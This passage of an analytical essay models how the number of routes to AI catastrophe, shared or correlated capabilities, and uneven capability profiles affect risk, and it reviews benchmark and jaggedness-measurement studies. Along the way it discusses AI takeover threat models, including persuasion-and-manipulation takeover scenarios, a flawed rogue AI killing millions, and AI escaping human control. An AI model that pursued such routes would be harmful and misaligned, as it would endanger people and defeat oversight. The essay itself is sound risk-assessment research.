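The third assumption is the closest to the chess example, because gaining 50 rating points increases a player's odds of winning by about a third (ignoring draws). It is also the most favourable to the idea that many routes make danger arrive suddenly. At this rate, a single requirement would take about 15 years to go from a 10 to a 90 percent chance of being met, while the overall risk from a hundred routes would rise by the same amount in just over three years.

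Another of Moore and Shannon's theorems makes part of this result general. The form given in *Inflection points for network reliability* (Brown, Koç and Kooij, 2013) implies that if the requirements are independent and equally likely to be met, multiplying the odds of meeting each one by some factor greater than one multiplies the odds that the network works by at least that factor. A menu's odds therefore never grow more slowly than those of a single requirement.

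Under all three assumptions, adding routes makes the danger begin earlier, because it lowers the value of p at which the danger begins. It does not reliably make the rise in risk more sudden. Under the second assumption, risk rises more slowly with a hundred routes than with one. The speed of AI progress matters at least as much as the set of routes, since doubling the growth rate in the first row would halve every number in that row.

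The argument about the last missing ability needs a similar qualification. If a system already meets four of a route's five requirements, the chance that the route is open equals the chance that the system meets the fifth, and it rises only as quickly as that ability does. The route opens suddenly only if the final ability arrives suddenly, which is the point in dispute.

*How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* argues that people should have years of warning unless there is an enormous breakthrough. In 2025, the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete was doubling about every six months. The paper supposes that dangerous AI would need to manage tasks that take a person a year, which required a thousandfold increase, or about five years of progress at that rate. For the increase to happen within six months, progress would have to become ten times faster. AI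 has improved since then, so the remaining gap is smaller. The argument also considers only one threshold, and a route that does not require year-long tasks could open earlier.

In a sense, a route always opens suddenly. If someone knew a system's exact capability profile and the exact minimum for every requirement, they would see no gradual curve, only a route opening when the best-route score passed 1. The gradual rise in the formula comes from what people don't know about the system, or from differences among systems.

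### What does p stand for?

A p of 0.5 could mean that nobody knows how much skill a requirement takes, and that a particular system has an even chance of having enough. It could also mean that the minimum is known and half of all AI systems reach it. The formula gives 27 percent for ten routes in both cases, but the consequences are very different.

Suppose there are 20 AI systems. If they all have the same capability profile and the only uncertainty is about the minimum levels, there is a 27 percent chance that all 20 have an open route and a 73 percent chance that none does. If the minimum levels are known and the systems' capability profiles vary independently, about five of the 20 will have an open route on average, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent.

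This matters most when a person who intends harm can choose among AI systems. *AI in 2025*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because such people will look for the most vulnerable one. Each available system then gives them another way to attempt each route. The estimated risk can be close to 100% for the whole collection of systems even if it is low for a typical one.

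Testing that shows what a route requires would move the estimates for all systems at once, up or down. Where the systems really do differ, testing would reveal which ones have an open route, but the differences would remain. In practice p will probably reflect both uncertainty about what routes require and real differences between systems, and anyone who estimates it should keep the two separate.

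The probability p also does not measure the chance that an attempt at catastrophe succeeds. A system that meets every requirement might still fail through bad luck, or succeed on a second try. Accounting for luck and repeated attempts would require further probabilities.

### One easy route can outweigh many hard ones

So far every route has been equally likely to be open. Suppose instead that one route has a 20 percent chance and ten others have a 0.1 percent chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of the 11 is open is

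1 − 0.8 × 0.999^10 ≈ 20.8 percent.

Closing all ten unlikely routes would reduce the overall risk only to 20 percent, while closing the likely one would reduce it to 1 percent. The number of routes hardly matters here, because ten more equally unlikely routes would add less than one percentage point.

A route can be easier because it has fewer requirements. If p is 0.5, a route with two requirements has a 25 percent chance of being open, which is eight times the chance of a route with five. Adding it to ten five-requirement routes would raise the total from 27 percent to 45 percent, whereas adding another five-requirement route would raise it to only 29 percent. Looking for routes with few or easy requirements is therefore likely to be more useful than listing as many routes as possible.

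Whether or not the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is no lower than the chance for the most likely route and no higher than the sum of the chances for all the routes. The sum is an upper limit because it counts every case in which a route is open, and counts a case more than once if several routes are open together. The overall chance equals that of the most likely route if the others are open only when that one is, and it equals the sum if no two routes are ever open at once.

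For the menu with one likely route, the limits are 20 and 21 percent, so how the routes are related hardly matters. For ten routes with a 3.1 percent chance each, the limits are 3.1 and 31 percent. For a hundred such routes, they are 3.1 and 100 percent, and the formula's result of 96 percent depends almost entirely on assuming independence. Counting routes therefore makes a large difference only when no single route dominates, which is also when evidence about whether the routes tend to be open in the same circumstances matters most.

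The uncertainty is greater if the requirements within a route may be related, as the items on Soares's list are. A route with five requirements, each with a 50 percent chance of being met, could then have as much as a 50 percent chance of being open, or no chance if no system can meet all five.

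## What if routes share a capability, or capabilities rise together?

If there are a hundred routes with five requirements each, and each requirement has an even chance of being met, the formula for independent routes gives a 96 percent chance that at least one route is open. The formula assumes that no two routes need the same capability, and that a system's strength in one capability doesn't predict its strength in another. Both assumptions are probably wrong for AI. If routes share a requirement, the formula overestimates the risk. If capabilities rise together, it overestimates the risk when there are many routes but underestimates it when there are few.

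### A requirement on every route

Suppose that one of the five requirements, say planning, is the same on every route. To have an open route, a system must be able to plan and must also meet the other four requirements on at least one route, so

chance of an open route = p × [1 − (1 − p^4)^m],

where p is the chance of meeting each requirement and m is the number of routes. The part in square brackets is a probability, so it can't be more than 1, and the total can never be more than p. If p is 0.5, the total is 24 percent with ten routes and 50 percent with a hundred, compared with 27 and 96 percent if the routes share nothing.

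With ten routes, sharing the planning requirement makes little difference, because a system that can plan still has only a 48 percent chance of meeting the other four requirements on at least one route. With a hundred routes, it almost certainly meets them on at least one, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether it can plan. If every route shared two of its five requirements, the risk could not exceed p², or 25 percent, however many routes there were.

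If every route shares a requirement, the total risk can't exceed the chance that systems meet it, which may be higher or lower than their chance of meeting the other requirements. With a hundred routes, the total can't exceed 5 percent if systems have a 5 percent chance of meeting the shared requirement, but it could reach 95 percent if they have a 95 percent chance. For example, every route might require understanding language, but this hardly limits the risk from language models, which can all do so.

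A few routes that don't need the shared capability can also weaken the limit considerably. If 90 of the hundred routes need planning and the other ten don't, the chance of an open route rises from 50 to 63 percent. A system that can't plan then has a 27 percent chance of an open route instead of zero.

The six conditions at the top of Barrett and Baum's fault tree work the same way. Even if each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the total probability of that type of catastrophe could not exceed 53 percent.

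### Is any capability needed on every route?

The capabilities that routes most likely share are long-horizon planning (pursuing a goal through many steps over a long time), reliability and autonomy. Causing a catastrophe is a large undertaking, and small error rates compound over many steps. If a plan has 20 steps and each must work the first time, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the plan 12 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time.

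A system can be capable of something without being reliable at it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) had ten AI models play a game of opening boxes to find hidden tokens. On an easy version with pictures, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. They interpret such swings as a sign of inconsistency more than of inability.

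All three candidates seem necessary for an AI system to cause a catastrophe by itself, but much less necessary when a person is using the system to do harm. Jackson and colleagues list several ways AI can make cyberattacks more dangerous. It can make individual steps more likely to succeed, increase the number of attacks in a given time, let less skilled people carry them out, and help coordinate the stages. Only the last clearly requires the AI to plan. In the other cases, a person can choose the aim, divide up the work and check the results.

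The route still needs planning, but the person supplies it. Even if tests of the AI alone show that it can't plan, the route may still be open. Autonomy might not be needed either if people gradually handed institutions over to machines. Each system might do a narrow job under nominal supervision, and the danger would come from how many decisions people had handed over.

A weakness in planning may therefore limit the risk from AI systems that act alone without limiting the total.

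### Capabilities that are met or missed together

In terms of coin tosses, a shared requirement is a single coin that counts for every route, while correlated capabilities are separate coins that tend to land the same way up. If the correlation is perfect, the coins all land heads or all land tails, so a system meets every requirement or none. The chance that at least one route is open is then p, the chance that a single coin lands heads, no matter how many routes there are or how many requirements each has.

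With p at 0.5, perfect correlation raises the chance that a single route succeeds from 3 to 50 percent, and lowers the chance that at least one of a hundred routes succeeds from 96 to 50 percent. When capabilities are independent, a single route can fail at any of five separate points, but a hundred routes give a hundred separate chances of success. Under perfect correlation, the capabilities are either all present or all absent, so the routes all succeed or fail together.

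Whether perfect correlation raises or lowers the risk depends on p and the number of routes. When p is 0.5, it raises the risk for up to 21 routes and lowers it for more. At 0.8 it starts to lower the risk at five routes, but at 0.2 only at about 700. So while AI systems are still unlikely to meet any given requirement, correlation makes an open route more likely for any plausible number of routes. With a hundred routes and p at 0.2, perfect correlation raises the chance of an open route from 3 to 20 percent.

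The truth is probably somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. One way to represent this is to give each an even chance, which makes the overall risk the average of the two extremes. At p = 0.5, that average is 27 percent for one route and 73 percent for a hundred.

Another way is to give each system a general level of ability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A system at level 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. The average chance of meeting a requirement is still 50 percent, but stronger systems tend to meet more of them. The next table compares these cases.

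| How the requirements are related | 1 route | 10 routes | 100 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| Independent, but every route shares one | 3% | 24% | 50% |
| Even chance of independence or perfect correlation | 27% | 39% | 73% |
| General level of ability | 17% | 43% | 63% |
| All met or missed together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The number of routes matters less when capabilities are correlated. Going from one route to a hundred multiplies the risk by about 31 if capabilities are independent, but by less than four if they depend on a general level of ability in this way.

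Even perfectly correlated capabilities won't all reach the levels that routes require at the same time if some of those levels are higher than others. If a single level of ability determined everything a system could do, each route would open once that level met its most demanding requirement. The easiest route would open first, so adding harder ones would not increase the chance that at least one was open.

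### Do AI capabilities rise together in practice?

Researchers study whether capabilities rise together by comparing AI models' scores across *benchmarks*, which are standard tests for AI. If the models that do best on one benchmark also do best on the others, a single number for each model's general ability can stand in for most of the scores. Researchers use principal component analysis and factor analysis, two related methods, to measure how much of the variation in scores that number accounts for and how many more numbers would be useful.

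In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as the broad abilities of comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variation. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

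In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a more dominant general ability. One dimension accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three for about 97 percent. They also used simple tests and the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. Complex abilities may therefore rise along with simple ones. The models in both studies are long out of date.

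More recent studies also mostly find that one dimension dominates. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined major models released over several years. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of paid professional work. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also analysed leaderboard scores. The table gives the share of the variation that the largest dimension explains.

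| Study | Models | Tests | Largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings separately | 12 | 79% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the share was only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The analysis covered more varied tests, including computer games, computer-aided design and video.

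Researchers disagree more about how many smaller dimensions there are. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, while Zhu's main analysis found one. Part of the difference arises because Maimon and colleagues kept enough dimensions to account for 85 percent of the variation, whereas Zhu kept only those larger than random data would produce.

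Small dimensions can still be informative. Zhu withheld each of the four professional tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other tests. The average of those other tests accounted for 77 percent of the variation, while three factors accounted for 81 percent. Three factors did better than the average with the most accurate prediction methods, but worse with some less accurate ones.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. It settled on one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and concluded that treating benchmarks as independent understates how closely they are related. However, many of the models were modified versions of a few originals, so they provide much less evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

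The exceptions may be concentrated in certain subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most academic subjects followed general ability closely, but mathematics and physics were among the clearest exceptions. A route that relied on one of the exceptions would be harder to assess from a model's overall score.

### How much of this is just progress over time?

A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so a study that includes both will find strong correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI, which gives this warning, found a median correlation of 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

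Removing the effect of release date lowered the largest dimension's share from 90 to 77 percent in Krakauer's data. In Zhu's data, it fell from 75 to 60 percent of the variation that the tests have in common, though the margin of error included no fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) controlled for model size instead, and the average correlation across 4,395 models and 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. General ability still matters after these corrections, but probably less than it appears to in the raw figures.

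Whether to correct for time depends on the question. A forecast of how the risk will change over five years should keep the time trend, because capabilities that improve over the same years do rise together. Judging whether any of this month's models has an open route requires the correlation among models of the same age, which is likely to be lower.

Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. Across four tests, the largest dimension's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second group had only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

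Krakauer's evidence for hidden specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After removing the general dimension from five tests, Krakauer found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. But all five tests counted almost equally towards the general dimension, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there is no specialisation.

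### Why do the scores move together?

Epoch AI's analysis gives two possible reasons for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

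A second, much smaller dimension in the analysis gave slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the dimension is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the improvement there apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics.

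The distinction matters more for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary ones. In a deep world, skill at deceiving people or designing pathogens would rise with everything else, whether or not anyone trained for it. In a contingent world, it might lag if no customer wanted it or if developers chose not to train for it. Correlations between commercially useful skills would then overstate how closely the capabilities on a route are related. Assuming an even chance of independence or perfect correlation, as in the third row of the first table, is roughly the same as giving equal probability to extreme versions of the two worlds.

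### Correlated capabilities can still be uneven

Capabilities can be strongly correlated across models even when each model is much better at some than at others. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in understanding images. The correlation is perfect because the scores rise in step, yet each model scores 60 points lower on images than on mathematics. None of the three could follow a route that needed 60 in mathematics and 50 in understanding images.

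Analyses of this kind usually start by putting every test on a common scale, with the average model at zero. This removes differences in average performance between tests, so even if one general dimension accounted for all the variation, every model could still be much stronger on some tests than on others.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation on standard benchmarks, but models that did well overall could still do poorly on puzzles that people find easy. In a version of the box game with pictures, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the same information was also given as text. Only two of the ten models they tested did poorly on the same tasks as people. The other eight showed no clear relationship or tended to do relatively better on tasks that people found hard.

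Two models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with very different results across the eight skills, despite ratings of 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Those two models might have different routes open, or one might have an open route and the other none.

So a correlation helps predict how a new model will compare with earlier ones, but finding out whether the model meets a particular minimum requires measuring the capability itself.

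### Why risk models assume independence

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is "rarely justified". They expect the capabilities of language models to be highly correlated across the steps of a scenario. For example, a model that helps create malware probably also helps avoid detection.

Modelers often assume independence because correlations are difficult to estimate. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. A hundred routes with five separate requirements each would have 124,750. Estimating the correlations can also add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of including them. Jackson and colleagues consider this a good reason to keep models small.

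A simpler approximation is to estimate how closely each requirement follows a general level of ability, which takes one number per requirement instead of one per pair. Benchmark studies could provide initial values for skills such as coding, but they would help less with persuasion or avoiding detection, which standard benchmarks seldom test.

Assuming that capabilities are independent probably makes the estimate for each route too low. Multiplying five chances of 50 percent gives about 3 percent, whereas the model with a general level of ability gives 17 percent. Assuming that the routes are independent makes the overall risk look too high. The two errors would cancel out only for a particular combination of p, the number of routes and the strength of the correlation, and nobody knows any of these for AI.

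## Is an uneven AI more dangerous than an even one?

AI systems can improve at everything together and still be much better at some things than at others. Observers disagree over whether those gaps make people safer. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that more uneven capabilities lower the estimated chance of doom. A reader replied that unevenness also makes the danger arrive sooner, because an AI needs only one superhuman ability that is enough to win, such as persuasion, hacking or some kind of engineering.

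Another reader thought neither view was justified, because nobody knows which capabilities a catastrophe requires. The requirements may be more disjunctive than they seem, in which case a low score on an ability wrongly considered essential will give false comfort. Or they may be more conjunctive, in which case AI may be weak at something essential that nobody thinks to measure, and that weakness will protect people without their knowing it.

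Mowshowitz treated some gaps as reassuring but, in the same list, counted it as bad news if coding and AI research are among AI's relative strengths. Two equally uneven systems could therefore move the estimate in opposite directions.

### Is one superhuman ability enough?

Scenarios named after one ability tend to need others as well, so a system's weaknesses can still matter even if one of its abilities is very strong. TakeOverBench's scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* combines communication, social engineering and long-horizon planning. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* raised the case of an AI with superhuman persuasion that could not run civilisation without people. Such an AI might gain control of governments, but it would need people to keep the power stations running, so wiping out humanity would also destroy the AI.

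Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, represents an AI agent's effect on the world as

IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge, and C is control, meaning the actions that the agent's permissions, tools and physical access allow. Each runs from 0 to 1. The terms stand for three ways of having an effect: working out something new and acting on it, following a known procedure, or simply using whatever power the agent already has.

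Suppose the three quantities average one third. An even agent scores 0.48, an agent with 1 in intelligence and 0 in the others scores 0, and an agent with 1 in control and 0 in the others scores 1. Control appears in every term, so a high value in another quantity can't make up for lacking it. Luuk offers the formula only as a schematic, so the exact scores mean little. The zero for pure intelligence comes from a more solid premise, that thinking has no effect on the world until someone or something acts on it.

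Luuk also simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. The more intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. Even an agent that always made the best available choice needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were quick, as in software. This limit on how much intelligence speeds up discovery is partly built in, because even the more intelligent agents in the model can't invent faster tests. Luuk acknowledges that the limit is much weaker for routes that involve only software.

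An AI doesn't have to beat people at everything to be dangerous, as Sotala argued. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* suggests that some abilities irrelevant to catastrophe might even be harder for AI to reach than the strategic ones. Sienicki and Sienicki add that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. Most routes to catastrophe probably need more than one ability but far fewer than all of them, so unevenness could raise or lower the risk.

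### Five profiles on the invented menu

In the invented menu, Route 1 requires level 8 in cyber and level 6 in planning. Route 2 requires 8 in biology and 5 in persuasion, and Route 3 requires 8 in persuasion and 7 in planning. The table compares five capability profiles. The spread is the standard deviation of a system's four capability levels, so a perfectly even system has a spread of zero.

| Cyber, biology, persuasion, planning | Average | Spread | Best-route score | Open route |
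|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 2, 6 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.00 | Route 1 |
| 2, 9, 6, 3 | 5 | 2.7 | 1.13 | Route 2 |
| 2, 1, 9, 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.13 | Route 3 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | none |
| 9, 9, 1, 1 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.20 | none |

The even system has the highest average capability but no open route. Three of the uneven systems each have a different route open, although each is very weak at something. The most uneven system, with two capabilities at 9, also has no open route, because no listed route needs only its two strengths, cyber and biology.

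A system whose capabilities average 5 must be uneven to be dangerous here, but unevenness is usually not enough. There are 891 ways to give the four capabilities whole-number levels from 0 to 10 that average 5. Every route on this menu requires at least one capability at 8 or above. Of the 891 combinations, 730 meet that requirement, but only 183 open a route.

When the average is higher, an uneven system can be less dangerous than an even one. An even system at level 8 has all three routes open. A system with cyber 10, biology 7, persuasion 10 and planning 5 also averages 8 but has none open, because it falls just short on each. It is the only one of the 165 whole-number profiles averaging 8 that opens no route, so for these three routes, unevenness gives very little protection once the average is that high.

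The risk depends on which routes exist as well as on the system's average capability. If the only route needed 6 in every capability, the even system in the table would be the only dangerous one. An uneven system with an average of 6 could not take that route, because at least one of its capabilities would be below 6.

Unevenness therefore raises the danger when a system's strongest capabilities match a route that needs some capabilities much more than others, and lowers it when the routes need broad capability. It remains unresolved which kind of route exists in practice.

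### Equal average, equal peak or equal date?

Some of the disagreement doesn't depend on the menu, because people can mean different things by "more uneven". The profiles above mostly compare systems with equal averages, but someone might instead compare systems whose best capabilities are equally good. An even system with a peak of 9 has 9 in everything, and lowering three of its capabilities gives the profile 9, 3, 2, 6. If a route sets only minimum levels, lowering a capability can close it but never open it. So in this model an uneven system is never more dangerous than an even one with the same peak, and Mowshowitz's view holds whatever the menu contains.

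*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) compares systems whose worst capabilities are equally good. An uneven system is then an even one with some capabilities raised, which can add routes to catastrophe but not remove any. By the time a very uneven system matches people at its worst task, it will be far ahead of them on average and further still at its best. Anyone who waits for AI to match people at everything before worrying will therefore be late. Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator here, "closer to the opposite of caution".

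The reader who replied to Mowshowitz was comparing the two kinds of progress at the same date, to see which produces a dangerous system sooner. Suppose developers start from zero and can add four points a year in total. If they spread the points evenly across all the capabilities, all three routes open after eight years. If they spend them only on biology and persuasion, in the proportions Route 2 needs, that route opens after three years and three months. If they split them evenly between cyber and biology, both reach 10 after five years, but every route is still closed.

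A fixed budget of points may not be realistic. Training for one capability may improve others, and a system that is very good at AI research might speed up progress on everything. That is presumably why Mowshowitz worries about AI being relatively strong at coding. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) also suggest watching for peaks in skills used to develop AI.

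The cause of the gaps also matters. A new training method that raises only some capabilities makes this year's systems more uneven and more dangerous. If the gaps instead arise because some capabilities turn out to be unexpectedly hard to improve, the systems are just as uneven but less dangerous than if those capabilities had improved as expected.

Coey also distinguishes situations where one success is enough, so an AI's best performance matters, from those where one failure can be disastrous, so its worst matters. An example of the first is a mathematician who needs a single correct proof and can easily check it, and an example of the second is a chatbot that might worsen a user's psychosis. Assessing an AI's routes to catastrophe requires looking at both its strengths and its weaknesses, and the best-route score combines them. A weakness can close some routes, but the AI may still be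 dangerous through others that don't need the ability it lacks.

### Too flawed to conquer the world?

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, thinks early artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be too flawed to conquer humanity. All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so AGI will probably have flaws too. Developers will remove the ones that hurt its ordinary work and leave the rest. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories didn't weaken his chess, and an AI could likewise be brilliant at its job while holding equally strange beliefs about everything else. Since nobody will be building AGI to take over the planet, titotal expects it to be especially unreliable at that task.

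On this view, a takeover requires many capabilities, each at a high level, and an uneven system is likely to fall short in at least one. According to titotal, some steps could not be worked out in advance and would need trial and error, which people might notice. Specialised systems might also outperform general ones, just as a champion runner, cyclist and swimmer would together beat the best triathlete in a relay. Advanced AI might then consist of many narrow systems with a manager of modest ability.

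A commenter objected that companies will train AI in much of what a takeover requires, because they will want it to plan strategically, influence people, defend computers, develop technology and run large organisations. These skills overlap with taking control far more than skill at chess overlaps with sound beliefs about conspiracy theories. The objection seems right about skills with a commercial use, but it is weaker for any without one, such as carrying out a long plan while people actively try to stop it.

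Titotal's argument also concerns world conquest, which is harder to achieve than a catastrophe. Titotal is optimistic partly because failed attempts would serve as "warning shots" that lead people to tighten security and regulation. In one of titotal's examples, a flawed rogue AI kills ten million people before someone stops it, which would meet Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. Even if flaws reliably prevent conquest, they may not prevent disasters on that scale, because a less ambitious route can have fewer requirements and lower minimums.

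### Gaps that people can fill

Titotal considers an AI that acts alone. When a person uses AI to do harm, the person's abilities can cover some of the AI's weaknesses. Coey's economic model of people working with AI is useful for seeing how much difference this makes. In the model, each task goes to the person or the AI, whichever is better at it, and output is the product of how well each task is done, so one badly done task spoils the whole output.

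Suppose a project has four tasks and a person has a 50 percent chance of completing each. The person alone completes the whole project about 6 percent of the time. An even AI with the same chance on every task does no better, and splitting the tasks between them doesn't help. An uneven AI, with a 90 percent chance on two tasks and 10 percent on the other two, completes the project alone less than 1 percent of the time. But if it does the two tasks it is good at and the person does the rest, the chance rises to about 20 percent.

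The two AIs have the same average, but the uneven one is much worse alone and much better as an assistant. Unevenness may therefore reduce the risk that AI escapes human control but increase the risk that people misuse it. Morris and colleagues make the first point, suggesting that a very uneven system might need people to bridge its gaps and so pose less risk of loss of control than an even one.

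How much people can exploit this depends on whether they can divide the work. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy to split into separate tasks, so a person must either give AI the whole bundle of tasks or do them all themselves. If every bundle mixes tasks AI does well with tasks it does badly, an uneven AI adds little.

### When the weakness is the hazard

*Don't cut yourself on the jagged frontier* tells a story in which a weakness causes the catastrophe instead of preventing it. A well-meaning superintelligence called MegaBrain invents a reactor that runs on tiny black holes, but lacks the wisdom to foresee that some of them will escape and swallow the Earth. In another version, MegaBrain sees the danger, but an energy department is so eager that it ignores the warning. The department and its AI then have uneven capabilities as a pair, even though the AI is superhuman at everything.

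Some accidents require one capability to be high and another to be low, for example invention of at least 8 and judgement below 5. A system with invention at 9 and judgement at 3 could have this accident, but raising its judgement to 9 would prevent it. Such accidents are an exception to the rule that unevenness can't add danger when two systems have the same peak capability. Coey describes a case closer to present systems, in which an AI is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether the person asking means harm.

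One speaker in the story replies that the dangerous period should be short, since AI is improving quickly and its judgement will soon catch up. A commenter suggests a different remedy, an AI that can identify the tasks it can't do safely and decline them, however uneven its abilities. Language models have been poor at identifying their limits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which models mostly stated 80 to 100 percent confidence, whether or not their answers were right.

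### Will the gaps last?

If AI soon becomes equally good at everything, the dispute over unevenness will matter only for a short time. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, expects the gaps to persist. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives several reasons:

- Developers can train AI intensively on tasks with results that are easy to check, such as mathematics and code. Business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong.
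- A codebase is already text that a model can read. Much of what an office worker knows is in outdated documents, awkward software and relationships with colleagues.
- Scientists want AI to help them and don't try to trick it, but hackers and military opponents do.
- Physical work is harder for AI than mental work, and many apparently mental jobs depend on hands-on experience.

The main counterargument is that AI will eventually automate AI research and use it to remove its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that this could happen and that AI may surpass people at most or all things in the long run. Morris and colleagues also expect unevenness to last, but allow that it may be limited to one period of development.

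Toner thinks a future in which AI stays uneven could still be disruptive and risky. The order in which capabilities arrive would matter more, and Toner's reasons for expecting unevenness give some idea of that order. Skills that a computer can test automatically should come early. Finding flaws in software is a plausible example, because an attempt either works or fails. Skills that depend on laboratory experience or on managing groups of people should come later, so routes to catastrophe that need only the early skills would open first. Toner's point that AI is less dependable when people are trying to make it fail is more encouraging, because people would resist an attempted catastrophe.

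Uneven progress could also give people time to prepare. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* suggests that if dangerous capabilities appear at different times or in different models, researchers could study each one before any system combines them. They couldn't do this for capabilities nobody is tracking, and the paper says there are probably many of those. Toner argues that because AI may improve unevenly, people who want it to be especially good at defensive work, such as protecting computers or preventing disease, should work on those skills now. Waiting for better systems might make sense if AI were going to improve evenly.

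### How do researchers measure unevenness?

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose measuring each capability against people. For each task they calculate

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ,

where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person, or the average expert if experts are the comparison. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its *jaggedness index*. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything has an index of zero.

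Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, so its index was only 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and the figures are meant only as a worked example, but they show why a lower index need not mean less danger. The newer model was more even because it had improved on both tests, and more on the weaker one. If those were the only capabilities that mattered, every route open to the older model would also be open to the newer one, and perhaps others as well.

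The index also ignores which capabilities are strong. In the invented example, there are 24 ways to assign the levels 9, 6, 3 and 2 to the four capabilities. All have the same average and spread, but only four open a route. Morris and colleagues suggest capping z, for instance at 3, to stop one extreme result from dominating the index. The cap is sensible for a summary, but it removes the difference between a system that is slightly better than the best people and one that is far better, and that difference might decide whether a route is open.

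Even the full profile compares AI with people, not with what a route requires. A system that matched the average expert at everything could still be well above the minimum for one requirement and well below it for another. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends using several kinds of measurement together and notes that tests of dangerous capabilities are relevant to policy even when the results don't follow general averages.

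Rating each capability at a single level can hide further gaps. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) treats general and scientific creativity as separate tasks because a model's abilities may shift between tasks that seem similar, so a single rating for "creativity" could be misleading. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes finer variation, where a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A system might be above a route's minimum on average and still fail at the particular task the route involves.

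Measuring this finer variation is difficult. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested language models on strategy games and calculated how far each model's strength at a game differed from what its results on similar games predicted, after allowing for chance. The researchers split the data for nine models into random halves and compared how the models ranked by unevenness in each. Llama 3.3 70B was the most uneven in both halves, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.57, so the method can identify an unusually uneven model more reliably than it can rank the others.

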